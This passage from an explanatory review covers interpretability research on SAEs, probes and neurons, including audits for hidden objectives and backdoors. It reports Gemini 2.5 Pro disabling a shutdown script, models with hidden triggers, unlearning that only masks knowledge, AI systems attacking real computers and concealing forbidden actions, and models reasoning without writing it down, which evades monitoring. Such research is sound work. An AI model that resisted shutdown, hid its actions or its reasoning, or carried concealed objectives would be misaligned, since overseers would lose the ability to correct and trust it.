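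These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples should therefore probably train a classifier, but neurons might be a good place to start when a new kind of harm has to be detected before anyone has collected examples. For steering, the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods.

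Neurons can also help show what fine-tuning has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Neurons can be matched one to one because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, whereas a new SAE might divide the activations differently. The researchers used the comparison to build auditing methods that look for a trained behaviour in the weights. Their test models included some with hidden triggers and some that misbehaved more broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

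They also examined models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge of computer security. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In some models, the training appeared to install something like a backdoor that lowers accuracy on the relevant questions. A multiple-choice exam would give the same low score whether the knowledge was gone or only blocked, so looking inside the model adds something here to an ordinary test of behaviour. Another way to check would be to retrain the model briefly and see whether it regains the knowledge faster than it could have learned it from scratch.

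### Finding a hidden objective

Detection and steering start from a chosen concept, which an auditor may not have. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams had to discover what objective the researchers had trained into a model. The model, an altered Haiku 3.5, was later used to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send it prompts as an ordinary customer would, failed.

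The successful teams also had the training data, so the contest does not show that they succeeded because of their access to the hidden layers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that in a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing the data and examining SAE features worked best. Keyword searches worked only for people who knew what to look for. One promising technique, which needed neither the data nor the activations, was to have the model play a character other than its usual assistant. This character had the same knowledge but was less likely to hide it.

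Semantic search was also a good baseline. It converts each document into a vector that reflects its meaning, so a search for "ways to fool a grader" can find a text that uses none of those words. Marks concludes that understanding training data without interpretability methods is easier than the researchers had realised.

The game favoured searching the data in one respect, because the model had learned about its objective from documents written for that purpose, which a search could find. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that a real model's objective could come from more diffuse influences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder test by withholding the training data. AI agents with an NLA clearly outperformed those without one, but still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

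### Discovering what nobody was looking for

In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that these results are mixed because SAEs do badly at detecting or changing known concepts but better at discovering unknown ones. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree. They think someone with a clear question should build a dataset for it, and that SAEs are better for finding things nobody thought to ask about.

One example came from students supervised by members of the DeepMind team. While using SAEs to study why language models invent facts, the students found features that seemed to activate on names of people or things the model knew about, or on names it did not know. Nobody had supplied the concept of knowing facts about something. Strengthening these features could make the model invent an answer when it would normally say it didn't know, or decline to answer an easy question.

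SAEs can also suggest hypotheses about a collection of texts, even when the researcher isn't studying the model itself. The question marks in the harmful-intent data are a simple example. Smith and colleagues note that a researcher could look for such faults in a dataset using a small model that already has public SAEs, then train a probe on a larger model.

Simpler tools are competitive even here. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to show that many sentences in a well-known test of grammar were mislabeled. They then found that an ordinary probe could also reveal faults in datasets, if they looked at which texts from a large collection scored highest on it. Discovery is also harder to score than detection. If an SAE yields 50 hypotheses and one proves important, a fair comparison would count how many important hypotheses a language model could have proposed from the same texts,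 and how long a person would spend rejecting the other 49.

Reading what a model writes is often enough to explain its behavior. Nanda, Engels and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. They did not need to examine the model's activations. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown should take priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

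### What the negative results show

The harmful-intent experiment started a dispute about what caused its poor result. Marks argues that it tested whether a classifier works better on unfamiliar inputs when it depends on only a few understandable concepts, and did not really test SAEs. That idea could be false however good the SAE is, so even a perfect dictionary, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce a better probe. Marks had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

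A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. A slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap means that the SAE failed to find a direction that a linear probe found easily. The team had also changed its mind because SAEs had failed at other tasks, such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, and had known faults, such as absorption. The team member added that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

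Another participant in the discussion defended SAEs by arguing that a linear probe learns the human definition of harmful intent, because people supplied the labels. The model may have its own concept that overlaps with the human one but isn't identical, and the SAE may have found that. A researcher could test this by using both tools to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of the human labels. If the SAE feature predicted refusals better than the probe did, its lower score on the human labels would not be a fault.

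When a linear probe outperforms SAEs, what the result shows depends on how the probe is used. If it serves only as a classifier and nobody examines its direction, Marks does not count it as an interpretability method. Its success is then evidence both that people need interpretability less than they thought and that SAEs are a poor version of it. But if researchers examine the probe to find faults in a dataset, its success is evidence for interpretability and against only SAEs.

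Marks thinks interpretability is mainly valuable when no available data can isolate a concept. Suppose a classifier infers people's jobs from short biographies, and in its training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained on these examples can't separate job from gender, and more examples of the same kind won't help. Someone could instead read the labels of the classifier's SAE features and remove the features about gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully without any examples labelled for gender.

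A simpler method later did well on the same task by deleting gendered words, such as "she", from the biographies. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is now less confident that the SAE method would work on harder ones. The argument still holds, because not every unwanted concept can be removed by deleting a list of words. For example, an engineer might want a model to report what it believes rather than what it expects a human judge to believe, but both kinds of model would give the same answer on every example that the judge labels correctly. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

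These explanations are compatible. The SAEs are at fault for losing information in their reconstructions. Prompting did well in AxBench partly because the concept in the task had a name. The results on all 113 probing tasks count against the broader hope that understandable parts automatically make better tools, at least where labelled examples are available.

### How laboratories changed course

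Google DeepMind's team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority in 2025, after the harmful-intent experiment. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. In hindsight, they thought this had taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They thought they had learned much more from tests on practical tasks.

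They ask researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, and to try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering. They would develop a new method only if these failed. They don't rule out that complete reverse engineering could succeed with more time, but would judge it by the same practical results. They also warn that a task can be a bad substitute for the goal. A lie detector, for example, could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss every lie that a model plans without saying so.

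Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction, though its reasons have more to do with how current models behave. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what led to such behaviour, and often what the model was representing when it acted. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

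Lindsey also expects reading a model's reasoning, one of the best baselines, to become less effective. It works only if the model writes down what matters, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have gone differently if the model had not written down its confusion. A method that is less effective than reading the reasoning today could therefore be more effective later without having improved, so researchers will have to repeat these comparisons with each generation of models.

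The main comparisons to date are:

| Task | Best simple baseline | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | Linear probe | Baseline beat SAE features on unfamiliar prompts | 2025 |
| 113 yes-or-no tasks | Ordinary probes | SAE probes gave no average improvement | 2025 |
| Steering towards a named concept | Prompting | Baseline beat SAE features and other steering methods | 2025 |
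| Suppressing recognition of tests in Sonnet 4.5 | Vector from one pair of prompts | SAE features did no better | 2025 |
| Finding a hidden objective with the training data | Semantic search | Baseline and SAE features both worked well | 2025 |
| Finding its cause without the training data | AI agents without an NLA | 12–15% success with an NLA, under 3% without | May 2026 |
| Predicting which feature will steer | Activating texts and promoted words | Adding connections improved the normalised rank from 0.446 to 0.355 | May 2026 |
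| Detecting harmful text without labelled examples | Keyword or similarity search | Neurons generally did better | November 2026 |
| Detecting harmful text with labelled examples | Trained classifier | Neurons usually did worse | November 2026 |
| Switching off a hidden behaviour | Random directions | A probe's direction did no better | November 2026 |
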